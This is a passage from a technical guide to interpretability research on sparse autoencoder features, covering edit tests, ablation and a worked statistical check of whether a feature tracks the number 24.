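|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "open" feature | 600 | 20 | 97% | 60% | 0.74 |
| + "Open" feature | 850 | 30 | 97% | 85% | 0.90 |
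| + "open source" feature | 950 | 70 | 93% | 95% | 0.94 |
| + general adjective feature | 1,000 | 2,070 | 33% | 100% | 0.49 |

The second and third features each raise F1 by more than 0.03, so they belong in the group. The fourth fires on every remaining occurrence of the token but makes the group useless as a detector. As with any search over many features, the final score should come from held-out data.

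In this example, the researcher should claim that three features together track "open", and a monitor would have to watch all three. If many specific features each cover a few of the misses instead, adding a small group of them won't raise F1 much. The researcher can then still make the claim about one feature, as long as they list the known exceptions and report the recall. To call those exceptions absorption, they also need to show that the other features supply the missing information, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short". If no other feature accounts for the misses, the information may be in the part of the model's activity that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, in which case adding more of its features won't recover it.

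## Testing whether the feature responds to the token or to its meaning

In ordinary text, "24" usually stands for the quantity 24, so a feature that responds to the characters fires in mostly the same places as one that responds to the quantity. More text of the same kind won't show which one a feature responds to, so a researcher has to edit the text so that the token appears without the meaning, or the meaning without the token, and check whether the feature still fires.

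### Four edits

The table applies four edits to the invented sentence "The recipe needs 24 eggs", on which the feature fires.

| Edit | Example | If the feature fires | If it doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same token, another meaning | "Route 24 stops here" | It doesn't need the quantity | The token isn't always enough |
| Same meaning, other words | "The recipe needs two dozen eggs" | It doesn't need the token | It doesn't follow the quantity across wordings |
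| Token inserted into unrelated text | "The senator 24 resigned on Friday" | It doesn't need its usual context | The token alone isn't enough |
| Token removed from its usual text | "The recipe needs 30 eggs" | It needs neither the token nor the quantity | The surrounding text isn't enough |

The four results are more informative together, because a single edit rarely shows whether the feature responds to the token or to its meaning. For example, if the feature doesn't fire on "Route 24", it could be a quantity feature, or it could fire on "24" only in recipes.

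| What the feature follows | Route 24 | Two dozen eggs | Inserted 24 | 30 eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token "24" | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| "24" in recipes only | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| Recipes | silent | fires | silent | fires |
| The quantity 24 | silent | fires | unclear | silent |
| Either the token or the quantity | fires | fires | fires | silent |

The inserted "24" is a poor test of a quantity feature, because the model may or may not treat a stray number as an amount. Real features give less tidy results than these, so it's best to report how often the feature fires after each edit and how its average activation compares with its average on the originals. If the activation falls from 8 to 3 when "24" names a bus route instead of a quantity, both the token and the quantity probably contribute.

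No position in "two dozen" corresponds exactly to "24", so the researcher should take the highest activation over the phrase. The originals and edits should come from at least ten documents, as with any other score. Asking the model how many eggs the recipe needs is also useful. If it can't answer from "two dozen", the feature's failure to fire on that phrase is weak evidence about the feature.

The same edits work for words. Wang and colleagues give an example for backtracking, where a writer abandons one approach for another. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but doesn't express backtracking.

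### Candidate reasoning features

Ma and colleagues ran tests of this kind on features that seemed to detect reasoning. Researchers often find such features by comparing step-by-step solutions with other text and picking the features whose activations differ most. But step-by-step solutions also contain more words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so this method would also pick a feature that responds only to one of those words.

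They required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- Reasoning specificity: it fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- Non-spurious correlation: it doesn't fire on other text just because that text contains phrases such as "therefore".
- Semantic invariance: its activation stays about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

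To find candidates, they took reasoning text from two datasets, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of general questions, and compared it with general web text. They used 1,000 excerpts from each source and recorded each feature's highest activation in each excerpt. They then calculated the difference between the averages in standard deviations, a measure called Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

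The researchers kept the 100 features with the highest d for each combination of model, layer and dataset. The average d of the selected features was between 0.68 and 1.04, which is a medium to large effect but doesn't make them good detectors. When the researchers instead ranked the features of one layer by AUROC, the top 100 had an average d of 0.83 but an average AUROC of only 0.67. This means that such a feature activated more strongly on a random reasoning excerpt than on a random web excerpt about two thirds of the time. Many candidates were therefore doubtful by the first criterion, before the other tests began.

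### Inserting the tokens

For the second criterion, Ma and colleagues inserted a feature's strongest tokens into web text in eight ways. In four of them, they took three of the feature's top ten tokens and either put them at the start, spread them through the text, replaced random words with them or wrote them as a list. In the other four, they inserted pairs or triples of tokens, sometimes to keep a token together with the words that often precede it. They then calculated d between edited and unedited excerpts and classified each feature by its strongest result.

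The shares in this table combine the 1,400 candidates from the 14 main configurations.

| Class | Effect of insertion | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8, p < 0.01 | 614 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 167 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 255 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | smaller or not significant | 364 | 26% |

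In each of these configurations, between 45% and 90% of candidates were at least weakly token-driven. The paper's abstract gives that range for all 22 configurations, but the other eight widen it to between 43% and 96%. Those eight include three more models on both datasets and two repeats with a different ranking of the features. The lowest share was in Gemma 2, and the highest was in one of the repeats. Only 1% to 8% of the Gemma 2 candidates showed a large effect.

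The headline result depends considerably on small effects. Two bell-shaped distributions whose means differ by 0.2 standard deviations overlap by about 92%, so a weakly token-driven feature responds only slightly to token insertion. Excluding weakly token-driven features lowers the headline share from 74% to 56% overall, and the share then ranges from 29% to 75% across the main configurations.

Counting only the best of eight methods matters less, since chance adds little to effects of this size. But it changes what the classes mean, because a feature that responds only when its tokens start the text gets the same class as one that responds wherever they appear. Reporting each method's results separately would distinguish the two.

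A more serious weakness is that the edited text is compared only with unedited text. Three stray words make a passage less natural, and a feature might respond to the disruption or to an odd opening rather than to those particular words. The paper describes no control with random tokens, such as inserting tokens of similar frequency, or another candidate's top tokens, by the same eight methods. Most of the large effects would probably remain under such a control, but some of the weak ones could disappear.

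Inserting the tokens did not consistently match the effect of real reasoning text. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, insertion raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on mathematical reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. A few features with very large activations probably dominate the averages. In another configuration, insertion had a larger effect than real reasoning, with an average d of 1.47 compared with 0.89. One likely reason is that every edited excerpt contained the tokens, whereas a 64-token excerpt of real reasoning may contain none of them.

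Even a large effect shows only that the tokens are enough to activate the feature, which may also respond to other things. A feature that fires on "wait" and also on backtracking expressed in different words would count as token-driven. Testing for this requires removing the tokens from reasoning text and checking whether the feature still fires. Ma and colleagues tested rewordings only on the context-dependent features, so we don't know whether the other 74% would fire without the tokens. Those features still fail the second criterion, but that criterion excludes mixed features by definition.

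### Searching for counterexamples

The researchers tested up to 20 context-dependent features from each main configuration, 248 in all. For each feature, they gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro the top tokens and some strongly activating excerpts, and had it propose what the feature detected. The model then wrote ten counterexamples per round: five texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and five rewordings of real reasoning that should not.

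Text without reasoning counted as a success if it activated the feature to more than half the feature's maximum activation on reasoning text. A rewording counted as a success if it kept the activation below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds. Gemini then judged the feature on all the evidence.

None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. None of the 126 features from the other configurations passed either. For example, one feature fired both on a passage that split a multiplication into steps and on advice about packing china, where the writer wraps the plates "separately" and the cups "individually".

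A search with enough attempts can make almost any detector fail. If each text had a 10% chance of fooling a feature, 50 attempts would produce at least three successes 89% of the time. The features in this study seem to have been much easier to fool. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 searches, and three quarters of these ended within two rounds, or ten attempts. At a 10% success rate, ten attempts would produce at least three successes only 7% of the time.

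Some of the counterexamples are debatable, though. In one text that supposedly contains no reasoning, hikers must first follow a marked ridge and then cross a glacier to get over a mountain pass safely. That is a plan, and a feature for planning ought to fire on it. In another, the original writer describes thinking about which areas of AI have advanced most, while the apparent rewording only says that generative AI is advancing rapidly. The subject is the same, but the rewording no longer describes anyone working out an answer, so a reasoning feature could reasonably not fire on it.

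The same language model proposed the explanations, wrote the tests and judged the results. The paper doesn't report testing the procedure on a feature already known to respond to meaning, so it's unclear how often it would wrongly reject one. The result of zero out of 248 would be easier to interpret if people checked the rewordings and the tests included a few such features.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that researchers select by comparing activations. They don't rule out features that combine a cue word with some aspect of reasoning. Information about reasoning could also be spread over many features, or the model could store it in a nonlinear form that no single feature captures. They recommend treating a difference in activation as a hypothesis to test.

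### Why an autoencoder might favor the cue

The same paper gives a theoretical reason to expect cue-word features. It describes the model's activity during reasoning as

h = av + bg

where v is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait" and a is its strength. The vector g varies randomly over m other directions and stands for the many ways of expressing the same reasoning, and b sets its size. If every direction is available and each activation costs λ, the autoencoder represents the cue with an activation of a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The expected share of the varying part's squared length that it represents is at most

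√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

If a = b and λ = b/2, the autoencoder keeps 56% of the cue's squared length. It keeps at most 48% of the varying part if m is 16, and at most 1.4% if m is 100. As m grows, the variation in each direction becomes too small to outweigh the penalty for an activation.

The result depends on treating reasoning as the part that varies. If all wordings of backtracking shared one direction, the autoencoder would keep that direction as easily as the one for "wait". The theory also describes how a trained autoencoder represents an input, not how it learns its features. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments.

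### Changing the alphabet

Rewording always risks changing the meaning a little. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) avoids this risk by using Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Converting text from one alphabet to the other by a fixed rule changes almost all the tokens but keeps the words and their meaning the same.

The study used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with rewordings. Native speakers checked the rewordings and corrected those that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural. They accepted 96% of the English rewordings as written but only 71% of the Serbian. Karne then recorded which features of Gemma 3 27B were active at the last token of each sentence, and measured the overlap between two sentences as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either.

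| What differs between the sentences | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet only | 0.73 |
| Wording only, in English | 0.63 |
| Language only, Serbian and Russian in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, language and wording | 0.39 |
| Those three and the meaning | 0.13 |

If both sentences have the same number of active features, an overlap of 0.73 means they share about 84% of those features, 0.39 means 56%, and 0.13 means 23%. So changing the alphabet left most of the features active, and many stayed active even when only the meaning was the same.

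These figures apply only to the end of a sentence, where the model has processed all the words. A full stop would be the same token in every version, which could raise the overlap between versions, but unrelated sentences would usually end with one too, and their overlap was only 0.13. Features that fire on a word or number in the middle of a sentence may behave differently.

Karne also tested whether individual features fired as their labels predicted. The study selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its reworded Russian version, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content. These features failed to fire on the Serbian sentence up to four times as often as on an English rewording. They also failed to fire on the Serbian sentence in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as on the same sentence in Latin script.

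The fourfold difference is an upper limit, because the way the features were chosen favors English and Russian. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem. But the study counts a feature as missing a sentence if it doesn't fire on the last token, even if it fired earlier.

All of these features had already matched the same content in English and Russian, so their failures don't mean that they follow tokens. Karne suggests that the model was trained on less Serbian text, particularly in Cyrillic. A feature that misses "two dozen" could likewise follow the quantity, but only in the forms the model handles best. For numbers, the closest equivalent of changing the alphabet is to write 24 in the digits used with Arabic script, ٢٤, after checking that the model interprets them correctly.

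### Rejecting features that a surface rule explains

These tests take too long to run by hand on every feature. Wang and colleagues used a quicker rule in their random sample of 1,000 features from each autoencoder. A language model read ten passages that strongly activated a feature and chose the best explanation:

- No reusable rule covers at least six passages.
- A rule about form alone explains at least eight.
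- One concept or function best explains at least six.

A feature counted as high-level only if the model labeled it with a concept and rated no single rule about form as sufficient. Rules about form included exact tokens, fixed phrases, names, markup, punctuation and local grammar. The passages could still contain related words. In the autoencoder trained to reconstruct average activity over spans of text, 348 features met this standard, compared with 172 in an ordinary token-level autoencoder.

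The rule is useful because it requires trying the simpler explanation first. A labeler who sees ten passages about shipping might write "maritime trade", even though the word "port" appears in all ten and explains the feature just as well. However, the language model sees only passages that activate the feature, so the rule can help narrow down the possible explanations before the four edits but can't replace them.

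Wang and colleagues also tested features for five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, on edited text. They fixed a feature and a threshold for each kind, then had a language model write two versions of each of 100 held-out passages. One version kept the reasoning but removed the cue words, and the other kept cue words and the topic but removed the reasoning.

The feature from the span-averaging autoencoder still detected 66% of backtracking passages that had no cue words. The features from two token-level autoencoders detected under 5%, which is no better than chance because the researchers had set every threshold to allow up to 5% false alarms on ordinary text.

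This is good evidence that the token-level features depended on particular words. It's weaker evidence of how much better the span-averaging autoencoder is, because the edits targeted the token-level features. The researchers removed the words that most activated those features in one version and kept them in the other, but did nothing similar for the span-averaging feature. They argue that this matches the practical need to find reasoning that lacks the usual cue words. On the original passages, one of the token-level autoencoders had the highest detection rate overall.

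### Effects on the output

Tests on the input show what activates a feature, but not what the model does with it. One quick way to estimate the effect on the output is to calculate the feature's logit weights. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token, before it converts the scores into probabilities. For feature i and token t,

logit weight = dᵢ · M · uₜ

Here dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, uₜ is the output vector for the token, and M is the weights between them. A positive value means the feature makes the token more likely.

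In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that the Arabic-script feature had logit weights near zero for most tokens and high weights for a small separate group of Arabic characters and tokens that encode parts of them. They list three ways such weights can overstate an effect. The weights may be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations. The feature may fire only where other features already make those tokens very unlikely. The calculation also replaces a normalization step with a linear approximation, which may be poor.

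Ablation avoids these problems by changing the model's activity and running the rest of the model. When Bricken and colleagues set the feature to zero throughout a passage, the model predicted Arabic tokens less well, and more so where the feature had been more active, but it predicted a full stop better. They also held the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of the numbers 1 to 10, and the changes in the output fitted the feature's label.

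Their model had only one layer, so the logit weights captured almost the whole effect. In a deeper model, later layers can use a feature in ways that the weights don't show, so ablation is the more reliable test.

### Ablating token features

Cho and colleagues ablated token features in every layer of several models. They chose features whose decoder direction was close to one token's embedding. Wherever such a feature was active, they removed its contribution,

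x′ = x − aᵢdᵢ

and measured the change in the logit of its token. For comparison, they ablated other features of the same autoencoder with similar activation sizes. They then tested whether the token features lowered their tokens' logits more than the comparison features did.

| Model | Autoencoders | Layers with a significant effect | Features whose token kept a similar rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
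| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

The effect was significant in 178 of 208 layers, but not necessarily large. The last column gives the share of features whose token stayed within twice its earlier rank among next-token candidates. Cho and colleagues take a high value as a sign that other features make up for the missing one. It could also mean that the missing feature contributed little.

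In Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, ablation lowered the logit by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Early ablations disturbed later layers more. These differences may be partly because the method selects different kinds of features at different depths. Gemma uses the same vectors for tokens it reads and tokens it writes, so a late feature whose direction is close to the vector for "24" may be predicting "24" rather than detecting it.

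Some of the effect is also expected from the choice of features, since removing a direction close to a token's own vector should lower that token's score. To check for this, the researchers compared the features with others equally close to a token's embedding, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases. Closeness to the embedding is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

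Removing a number feature had the largest effect, lowering the logit of its number by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.22 for function words and 0.06 for ordinary nouns. If the other logits stayed the same, the odds of the number would fall by about 41%, and those of the noun by about 6%. The change exceeded 0.1 in either direction for 58% of number features and 13% of noun features. But only 176 of the 26,594 features were for numbers, and the comparison combines models and layers. If a larger share of number features than of other features came from late layers, depth could explain part of the difference.

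The measurement also has limited relevance to a feature that fires on "24". The model is predicting the next token at that position, so a lower logit for "24" makes it less likely to write "24" twice in a row. A better test of whether the model uses the feature would measure predictions that depend on the number, such as "hours" after "open 24".

With the Gemma Scope and BatchTopK autoencoders, ablations at 92% to 100% of the starting layers affected at least one later layer, compared with only 31% to 34% with Llama Scope. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to how developers trained the autoencoders. However, they tested Llama Scope only on Llama-based models and the other two only on Gemma models, so the difference could come from the models.

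Comparisons within Gemma are more informative. For the same tokens in the same models, BatchTopK features had larger effects than Gemma Scope features. But in a controlled comparison of activation rules, Gemma Scope's rule produced the larger effect. The activation rule alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, and an ablation result from one set of autoencoders may not hold for another.

### Why a causal effect doesn't make a feature semantic

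The features in these ablations measurably affected the output, even though the researchers chose them for their link to a single token. The Arabic-script feature also affects the output. It fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu text, which share a script, so it follows the characters rather than any particular meaning. In both cases, ablation supports a label about the surface of the text.

Seeing a meaningful change in the model's behavior when a feature is strengthened doesn't show that the feature responds to meaning either. Ma and colleagues describe a feature that detects "wait". Strengthening it could make the model write "wait" more often, and the rest of the model might then produce a reconsidered answer, because reconsidering usually follows that word in the training text.

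They also strengthened three of their candidate features in Gemma 3 12B while it answered difficult questions. Accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature, although the abstract describes the changes as minimal. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so scores well below that suggest that the model often failed to give a usable answer. The intervention added twice each feature's maximum activation, which could have damaged the model's output regardless of what the feature represented.

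Suppose the model reads "The recipe needs 24 eggs, and a box holds 12" and has to give the number of boxes. Ablating a feature that responds only to the token "24" could make the answer wrong, because the model has to read the token to learn the quantity. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the feature represents the quantity. Ablation can still help distinguish a token from its meaning if the researcher applies it to the edited sentences.

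The version with "two dozen eggs" is more informative because ablating a quantity feature should spoil that answer too, while ablating a pure token feature would change nothing, since the feature wouldn't be active. Ablating other features with similar activations should spoil neither answer. If ablating the candidate changes neither answer, the model may still represent the quantity through other features.

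## A worked check of a feature that seems to track a number

Numbers are harder to use in an association test than most words, even though it is easy to search a text for "24". Small numbers appear in most mathematical texts, and writers can express one quantity in many ways. A "24" in a solution may also be a copy from the question, an intermediate result or the answer.

### Why numbers are difficult

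In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) counted the numbers in three collections of mathematics problems. Numbers below 1,000 made up 95% to 98% of the total. With so few numbers in use, each one appears often. If "24" made up 1.5% of the numbers in a collection, a solution with ten numbers would contain it about 14% of the time by chance.

Small digits are also more common than large ones. Under Benford's law, which holds for many kinds of data, the probability that a number begins with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% begin with 1 and under 5% with 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found digit frequencies close to this in a large public training collection. In a model that splits numbers into digits, features for "1" and "9" would therefore have very different base rates.

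The model's own output can be skewed too. Shao and colleagues built a test whose correct answers use every digit equally often, but Mistral 7B still wrote too many small digits, especially where an answer first went wrong. A researcher who scores a feature on the model's answers should therefore take the base rate from those answers, not from the correct solutions.

The number 24 plays different roles in GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes a problem in which a farmer has 24 gallons of milk left, and the solution copies the 24 from the question. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) quotes another, in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The solution computes 48/2 = 24 before reaching the answer, 72. In a third problem, Beth bakes four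 batches of two dozen cookies. Each batch holds 24 cookies, but the solution multiplies 4 by 2 and then by 12, so "24" never appears.

A search for "24" finds the milk and the clips but misses the cookies. It also doesn't distinguish a feature for copied numbers from a feature for computed ones, so it helps to label each occurrence with its role and score the roles separately. GSM8K solutions contain calculator annotations that repeat each calculation, and anyone counting positions should remove these first.

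The match rule has to suit the text. To compare how often numbers occur in a huge collection, *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) counted a number only if it had a space on each side. This rule keeps "24" from matching inside "2024", but it would miss "=24" and "$24", which are common in solutions.

The same quantity can appear as "24", "24.0", "twenty-four" or "two dozen", and a model may handle these forms differently. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), most text-embedding models were slightly more accurate with numbers written in words than in digits. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that language models can largely do arithmetic with numbers in unusual formats, though usually less accurately. Even when a model is equally accurate with every form, a feature may respond to only one of them.

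In an early case, *Successor Heads* (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on the numbers from 0 to 500, along with number words, days and months. Digits dominated the data, so the paper interpreted only the features for digits and checked separately whether they carried over to the other forms.

The same digits can also mean different things. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) points out that 101 or 911 can be a quantity or just a string of digits, depending on the context.

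In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors models assign to number tokens contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A feature that fires on 24 might therefore also fire on 14 and 34, or on all even numbers. The comparison numbers should include some with the same last digit as 24, some of similar size, and some with neither property.

A model can show a repeating pattern without having a usable representation of the last digit. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text as a transformer. The LSTM's pattern for 10 was stronger than the transformer's, but a simple classifier predicted the last digit from the LSTM's vectors no better than chance. The patterns also remained when the researchers replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to its frequency, so frequency alone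 can produce them.

A model can compute a number that appears in neither its input nor its output. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B which month comes six months after August. They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of its activity from month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the sum from the month question in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. The model handles clock times in a similar way, so it may compute 24 when asked for the time four hours after 20:00.

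### How Anthropic separated digits, sizes and sums

Lindsey and colleagues avoided many of these problems by varying both numbers in an addition. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded each feature's activation on the equals sign. They then plotted the activations on a grid, with one number along each side. The table shows what this method would reveal about five hypothetical features connected with 24.

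| What the feature follows | Sums on which it fires | Shape on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 24 as either of the two numbers | 199 | One vertical and one horizontal line |
| A total that ends in 4 | 1,000 | Evenly spaced diagonal lines |
| A total from 20 to 28 | 225 | One diagonal band |
| A total of exactly 24 | 25 | One diagonal line |
| One number ending in 6 and the other in 8 | 200 | A grid of separate points |

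At the equals sign, the model hasn't yet written the total. A search of the text up to that point would find "24" in 199 problems, but only two of them, 24 + 0 and 0 + 24, add up to 24. The search would therefore miss nearly all the activity of a feature that tracks the total.

In the earlier example of 36 + 59, the features for the approximate total and its last digit depend on intermediate "lookup table" features. For example, the feature for 6 + 9 supports the features for totals that end in 5.

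Such intermediate features are necessary because the model can't compute a feature for exactly 24 from the two numbers in a single step. Before the cutoff at zero, a feature's value is the sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Its values for 10 + 14 and 4 + 20 therefore add up to the same amount as its values for 10 + 20 and 4 + 14. If the feature fires on both totals of 24, it must also fire on 30 or 18.

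Interventions confirmed that the model processes the last digit and the size separately. When Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, while the features for a total near 92 stayed largely intact. The researchers also tested the lookup feature in a journal citation, where the model was adding a volume number to a year to predict the publication date. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

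The same features can contribute to a final answer or an intermediate step. Features for 4 + 5 normally push the model to write "9", but in (4 + 5) × 3 they also feed the multiplication that produces 27. Likewise, a feature for a computed 24 could be active when 24 is an intermediate step toward an answer of 72.

Other studies have found similar features in individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B and found neurons for the last digit of the total, the tens digit and whether the total is even. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that most transcoder features important for addition correspond to single neurons, and that ablating them lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The separation into digits and sizes is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the feature extraction method.

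### An invented "24" feature

Natural text rarely contains such a complete grid, so researchers usually have to start from an association. In this invented case, a researcher searches written solutions to math problems and finds a feature that fires mostly in those containing "24". The researcher settles on the feature, the match rule and the threshold before running the model on 1,019 other solutions, and stores only the feature's highest activation in each one to save space.

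The feature fires in 60 solutions, and 45 of them contain "24". Across the whole collection, 139 solutions contain it.

- Precision is 45/60, or 75%.
- The base rate is 139/1,019, or 13.6%.
- Lift is 75/13.6, or 5.5.

Chance would give about 8 matches in 60, so the association is strong. The researcher can say that most solutions in which the feature fires contain "24", but not that the feature fires on "24" itself. Recall is only 32% (45 of 139), so the feature would make a poor detector.

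### Removing the copies

One problem appears 20 times among the solutions. Every copy contains "24" and the feature fires in each, so this problem accounts for a third of the firings and 44% of the matches.

Keeping one copy of each solution leaves 1,000. The feature fires in 41 of them, and 26 of those contain "24". Precision falls to 63%, with a Wilson interval from 48% to 76%, and the base rate falls to 12%. Lift is still 5.3 because precision and the base rate fell by about the same proportion.

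The association still holds, since chance would give only about 5 matches in 41. But the researcher can no longer claim 75% precision, and recall has dropped to 22%.

### Hours and days

Many of the 41 solutions concern hours and days, and a day has 24 hours. To test whether the subject explains the association, the researcher asks a colleague who hasn't seen the activations to sort all 1,000 solutions by subject.

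| | Hours and days | Other subjects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Contain "24" | 42 | 78 | 120 |
| Feature fires | 30 | 11 | 41 |
| Matches expected from the subject alone | 21.0 | 0.9 | 21.9 |
| Actual matches | 24 | 2 | 26 |

Of the solutions about hours and days, 70% contain "24", so the feature's 30 firings on them should produce 21 matches even if it doesn't track the number. The 11 other firings should add about one more match. The subject alone therefore predicts about 22 of the 26 matches.

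Shuffling the activations among solutions on the same subject would give 26 or more matches about 4% of the time. The excess could be luck or a weak link to "24". The subject might also be too broad. Solutions that convert days into hours probably contain "24" more often than solutions that add up working hours, and the feature may activate more on conversions.

The feature doesn't track 24 in general, since it fires in only two of the 78 solutions that contain "24" but aren't about hours and days. It may still respond to "24" in solutions about hours and days.

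### Replacing "24"

To test that narrower claim, the researcher changes "24" to another number in the 26 matching solutions and checks whether the feature still fires. The replacement should be about the same size as 24. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) found that GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K problems with altered numbers, tended to have larger numbers than the originals. A change in a model's behavior on those problems could therefore come from the size of the numbers.

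Shrestha and colleagues' mildest test offers one solution, replacing each number with a different one of the same length. This also keeps the token count the same in models such as Qwen3, which, according to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), mostly splits numbers digit by digit.

The researcher replaces 24 with 31, which also has two digits but is odd and ends in a different digit. Some months have 31 days, so they repeat the test with 37. As a control, the researcher leaves "24" alone and changes a different number in each solution.

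| Edit | Solutions in which the feature still fires |
|---|---|
| "24" becomes "31" | 22 of 26 |
| "24" becomes "37" | 21 of 26 |
| A different number changes | 23 of 26 |

Removing "24" stops the feature from activating in four or five solutions, but changing another number does so in three, so the number 24 makes little or no difference. Running the model again also gives the positions missing from the stored data. In the original 26 solutions, the feature activates most strongly on "24" in three and on a unit of time, such as "hours", in 18.

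This edit removes the token but not always the quantity. Changing only the "24" in Natalia's solution to "31" would give 48/2 = 31, and the model could still work out that the correct value is 24. Removing the quantity would require changing the 48 to 62 as well, so that half is 31 and the total is 93. Shrestha and colleagues use templates for this kind of edit and reject versions with negative amounts. They also exclude problems that need division, because new numbers could give results such as half a person.

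No such edit is possible where 24 is the number of hours in a day, because the model has learned that fact and editing the text doesn't change it. The test therefore shows that the feature doesn't need the token "24", but the feature could still respond to the idea of converting days into hours.

The remaining claim is that the feature fires mainly in solutions about hours and days. These solutions account for 30 of its 41 firings but only 6% of the collection, a lift of 12. The feature fires in half of them, compared with 1.2% of the others. But the researcher thought of this label after reading these solutions, so the label needs to be tested on new ones.

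### Results that would have supported the number

If the feature had responded to the token "24", it would have fired in most of the 120 solutions containing that token, whatever their subject, and in few others. Changing "24" to "31" would have stopped it from firing in nearly all of those solutions, while changing a different number would have had little effect. It also would not have fired on 14, 34, 23 or 25, which would rule out a feature that responds to the last digit or the approximate size.

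Low recall alone wouldn't have ruled out a link to the token. Suppose the feature had fired in only 30 solutions, all about hours and days and all containing "24", and had stopped firing whenever "24" was replaced with "31". That would have supported the claim that it tracks "24" in that context.

Supporting a claim about the quantity would also have required rewording tests, such as checking whether the feature fired on Beth's batches of cookies. In Natalia's problem, a quantity feature would have fired when she had 48 friends but not when she had 62. A grid of additions could then have shown whether the feature responded to a 24 in the question or to a total of 24.

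### Reporting the result

A table like this gives readers enough information to judge the result and repeat the test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | Written solutions that the model read: 1,019, or 1,000 without copies |
| Match rule | "24" as a whole number, not as part of "2024", "1,240" or "24.5" |
| Unit | One solution |
| Threshold | Highest activation above 2, fixed on other solutions |
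| Counts | Feature fires in 41, "24" occurs in 120, both in 26 |
| Base rate | 12% |
| Precision and interval | 63% (48% to 76%) |
| Recall | 22% |
| Controls | Subject alone predicts 22 matches; 26 or more in about 4% of shuffles within subjects |
| Edit tests | Still fires in 22 of 26 with "31", 21 with "37" and 23 with a different number changed |
| Not tested | "Twenty-four", "two dozen", conversions of days into hours |

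The researcher shouldn't label this a "24" feature, but could accurately write: "In 1,000 different solutions, the feature fired mainly in those about hours and days, and it fired in half of those. Many contained '24', but the feature usually still fired when another number replaced it."
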